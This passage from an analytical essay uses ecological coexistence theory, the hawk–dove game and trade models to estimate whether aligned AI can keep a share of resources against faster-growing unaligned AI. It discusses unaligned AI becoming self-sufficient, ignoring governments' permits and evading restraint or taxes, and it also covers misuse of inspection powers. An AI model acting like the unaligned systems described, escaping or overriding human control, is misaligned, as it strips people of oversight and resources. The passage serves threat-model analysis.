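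That effect alone would delay the slower type's loss but not prevent it. If unaligned AI's growth-rate lead fell steadily from two percentage points when unaligned AI was rare to one point when it held nearly everything, the aligned share would take about 655 years to fall from 99% to 1%, instead of 460 with a constant two-point lead.

### How different the competitors must be

The ecologist Peter Chesson's work provides a general condition for coexistence. It depends partly on niche overlap, ρ (rho), which measures how strongly two species compete with each other relative to how strongly members of the same species compete. Overlap is 0 if the species don't affect each other, and 1 if rivals from the other species are on average as harmful as rivals from one's own. The condition also uses the ratio of the two species' average fitness, which describes how well each copes with competition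 overall. The two can coexist stably if:

ρ < fitness ratio < 1/ρ

With an overlap of 0.5, the weaker species survives if it is more than half as fit as the stronger one. With an overlap of 0.95, it must be more than 95% as fit. If the overlap is complete, the weaker species eventually disappears, however small its disadvantage.

Chesson's *Mechanisms of maintenance of species diversity* (2000) separates equalizing mechanisms, which reduce differences in fitness, from stabilizing mechanisms, which make each species limit itself more than it limits its rivals. Stable coexistence requires stabilizing mechanisms, since equalizing mechanisms alone can only slow the loss of diversity. Cheaper safety techniques are equalizing, because they narrow the growth gap without giving the aligned side an extra advantage when it is rare. Markets that only aligned AI could serve might be stabilizing.

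In the simplest model behind this condition, both species eventually fill the available space, and how quickly they do so doesn't affect which one survives. Fitness here therefore doesn't mean growth in an empty habitat, and the condition applies most directly to AI that has run into limits on land or energy. It would also be hard to use in practice. *Ecological Niches and Diversity Maintenance* notes that average fitness is easier to define in models than to measure in nature. Measuring it for AI systems could be harder still.

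### When aggressive competitors fight each other

A slower type can also survive because its rivals harm one another. The hawk–dove game, which grew out of a 1973 paper by the biologists John Maynard Smith and George Price, describes animals that meet in pairs and compete for food. Hawks fight until one wins and the other gets hurt. Doves retreat from hawks and share the food with other doves.

Suppose an animal gains 4 from the food and loses 10 from an injury. When a hawk meets a dove, the hawk gains 4 and the dove gets nothing. Two doves get 2 each on average. Two hawks average −3 each, since each has an equal chance of gaining 4 or losing 10. If 40% of the animals are hawks, hawks and doves both average 1.2. With more hawks than that, hawks do worse than doves, and with fewer they do better, so the balance is stable.

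If unaligned AI systems sabotaged one another, aligned systems that avoided fights might similarly keep a share of resources. But the conflict would make everyone poorer, since a population of only doves has an average payoff of 2 instead of 1.2. The aligned systems would also lose this protection if the unaligned systems were copies with the same goal and shared resources peacefully among themselves. Hawks that did this would outperform doves however common either was, and the doves would die out.

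### How trade can equalize growth

A similar balance may exist between countries. *The World Income Distribution* (Acemoglu and Ventura, 2002) models countries as AK economies, where a permanent productivity disadvantage would normally slow a country's growth forever. With trade, all the countries eventually grow at the same rate, even if they don't copy one another's technology.

This happens because each country makes different products. When a country builds up capital faster than the rest, it exports more of its own products, so their prices fall and further investment there becomes less profitable. A slower country's exports become relatively scarce and expensive, which raises the return on its capital. A country that stays less productive therefore has a lower relative income, but not a lower long-run growth rate.

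If two countries make equally many products and are equally patient, their incomes settle at:

relative income = relative productivity^((demand elasticity − 1) / export share)

Productivity here means how much new capital a country gets from its resources at given prices. Demand elasticity is the percentage by which foreign purchases rise when a country's export prices fall by 1%. Acemoglu and Ventura use an elasticity of 2.6 and exports worth 30% of income. With these values, one country's income relative to another's equals its relative productivity raised to a power of about 5.3. A country that is 1% less productive ends up 5% poorer, and one that is 10% less productive ends up 43% poorer.

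These losses are large but limited. Suppose the aligned side makes 99 of every 100 products and is as productive and patient as its rival, which gives it a 99% share. A 10% loss of productivity would lower that share only to 98.3%. If aligned owners were instead less patient, discounting the future at 2% a year while their rivals discounted it at 1%, their share would settle at about 98% in a world economy growing at 5% a year. In isolation, the same difference in patience would create a permanent one-point growth gap.

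### What the trade data show

Acemoglu and Ventura tested the mechanism on 79 countries between 1965 and 1985. At first they found no relationship between growth and export prices. They argue that technology hides the effect, because a country that invents better products can both grow faster and charge more for them. They therefore isolated the growth of countries that began below their expected long-run income and were still building up capital. For each extra percentage point of such growth, export prices fell by about 0.6 percentage points a year relative to import prices.

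The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% interval from roughly 0.1 to 1.1 points. Excluding the five oil exporters barely changes the estimate, but it is no longer statistically significant at the 5% level. Acemoglu and Ventura advise caution because the sample is small and comparisons between countries are hard to interpret.

The balancing effect is also slow. With their numbers, a country close to its long-run relative income closes about 1.1% of the remaining distance each year, so halving that distance takes around 60 years. A political crisis or a new technology could change the long-run balance before the two sides reach it.

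### If unaligned AI can make everything itself

Trade protects the slower side only if the faster side keeps buying from it. An unaligned AI with its own mines, chip factories and power stations might need very little from anyone else. The table shows the aligned side's long-run share at different levels of trade, assuming it makes 99 of every 100 products and the demand elasticity is 2.6.

| Exports as a share of income | Aligned share with 1% lower productivity | Aligned share with 10% lower productivity |
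|---|---|---|
| 30% | 98.9% | 98.3% |
| 10% | 98.8% | 94.8% |
| 3% | 98.3% | 26% |
| 1% | 95% | 0.0005% |
| 0% | 0% | 0% |

A small amount of trade is enough to make growth rates equal eventually, but by then the less productive side may own almost nothing, so equal long-run growth rates don't guarantee it a meaningful share.

The balance also requires the two sides to sell different things. If both offered the same programming service, the aligned version would not become scarcer as the unaligned side grew, because customers could use either. The balance would also fail if the faster-growing side kept adding new products in proportion to its income, because it would never have to sell more of each one and its export prices would not fall.

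Acemoglu and Ventura explain why countries might not keep launching new products as they grow. In their fuller model, producing each new type of good requires a worker, and wages rise as a country gets richer, so the number of products stays constant even as the country accumulates capital. AI could remove this limit, because a side that could build more AI workers whenever it needed them might keep launching products without labour becoming more expensive.

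Human customers may prefer aligned AI, but that preference has a limited stabilizing effect on its share. If people live on the earnings of aligned AI and spend the money on aligned services, the money only circulates within the aligned side. People's purchasing power also falls relative to the unaligned side's as the aligned share shrinks. The preference could bring in resources from the unaligned side if people received dividends or rent from that side and spent them on aligned services. It could also deprive unaligned AI of revenue while most of its customers were human, but this protection would weaken as people became poorer.

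A specialized market would help the aligned side more if the unaligned side had to buy from it. For example, governments might grant permits or access to land only through AI that people could inspect. The aligned side could then charge more as demand from unaligned AI grew. But it would lose this income if the unaligned side could do without those permits or ignore the governments that issued them. The aligned side would then have to compete on what it could do with the remaining resources, as S did after L stopped releasing acetate.

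### When being common helps

Being common can also help a side grow. Economies of scale can have this effect, and people can repair aligned systems after a shock only if they still have the means to do so. Christiano suggests another advantage, that a majority can tax or restrain a minority instead of imitating it. Suppose that unaligned AI would otherwise grow two points faster, but restraint slows it by four points multiplied by the aligned share:

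aligned growth − unaligned growth = −2 + 4 × aligned share

The two sides again grow equally fast when the aligned share is 50%, but this balance is unstable. Above 50%, the aligned side grows faster, gains share and becomes better able to restrain its rival. Below 50%, it can no longer restrain its rival enough to offset its own growth disadvantage. An aligned side that starts with 51% reaches 90% after about 420 years, while one that starts with 49% falls to 10% in the same time.

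Early losses of share therefore matter more than they would with a constant gap. When the gap is constant, an extra percentage point of growth for ten years improves the final ratio of the two sides' resources by the same factor whether it comes early or late. Near the threshold in this example, a share's distance from 50% doubles about every 69 years, so a small loss now could take much more effort to reverse later.

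A larger share also gives more protection against bad luck. If a disaster destroyed half of the aligned side's resources and none of its rival's, a share of 99% would fall to 98%, still far above the threshold. A share of 60% would fall to 43%, and the aligned side would then keep losing ground even without further disasters. Real political power might change more abruptly than in this smooth formula, for instance if a government lost the loyalty of its police or the use of its communications network.

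### What restraint costs

Restraining a minority usually takes fewer resources while it is small. Suppose the aligned side must spend the equivalent of a tenth of the unaligned side's resources on inspections and enforcement each year, and that this lowers unaligned growth by five percentage points, whatever the shares. The next table shows this spending as a percentage of the aligned side's own resources, along with the aligned side's resulting growth lead after accounting for its original two-point disadvantage.

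| Aligned share | Yearly cost | Aligned lead in growth |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.1% | 2.9 points |
| 90% | 1.1% | 1.9 points |
| 77% | 3.0% | about 0 |
| 67% | 5.0% | −2 points |
| 50% | 10% | −7 points |

Restraint lets the aligned side gain share only if it starts with more than about 77%. Between 67% and 77%, restraint slows the loss but doesn't stop it. Below 67%, it uses so many resources that the aligned side would keep more of its share by doing nothing. Without restraint, a two-point gap in growth rates would reduce a 99% share to 77% in 170 years and to half in 230, so the aligned side could lose its chance to reverse the decline while it still held about three-quarters of all resources.

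A tax can work differently because it raises money for the side that collects it. Suppose the aligned side taxes unaligned wealth each year and reinvests all the revenue. When the two sides are equal, a 1% tax takes one point from unaligned growth and adds one to aligned growth, enough to offset a two-point gap. At a 99% aligned share, the same tax adds only about 0.01 points to aligned growth. As long as the tax rate is below the growth gap:

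stable aligned share = tax rate / growth gap

A 1.6% tax would therefore hold the aligned share at 80%, and a tax of 2% or more would let it rise toward 100%. These figures assume that collection takes no resources and the unaligned side can't evade the tax. A 1% tax would in theory hold the aligned share at 50%, but people might lose the power to collect the tax before the share fell that far.

Restraining unaligned AI would also penalize some aligned systems by mistake. Suppose inspectors misjudge one system in 20, and aligned AI makes up 99% of systems. About 84% of the systems they penalize would then be aligned. If each penalty reduced growth by five percentage points, the aligned side would grow only 0.25 points slower on average and the unaligned side 4.75 points slower, so the policy would still protect the aligned share. But most of the people who lost money would have done nothing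 wrong, and they might use their influence to end the inspections.

Inspectors with enough power to stop unaligned AI could also use that power against other people, which is one reason Carlsmith worries about constraining competition. A group that controlled the inspections might label its rivals' systems unaligned and seize their resources. The official figures would then show a rising aligned share even if those resources no longer served the public.
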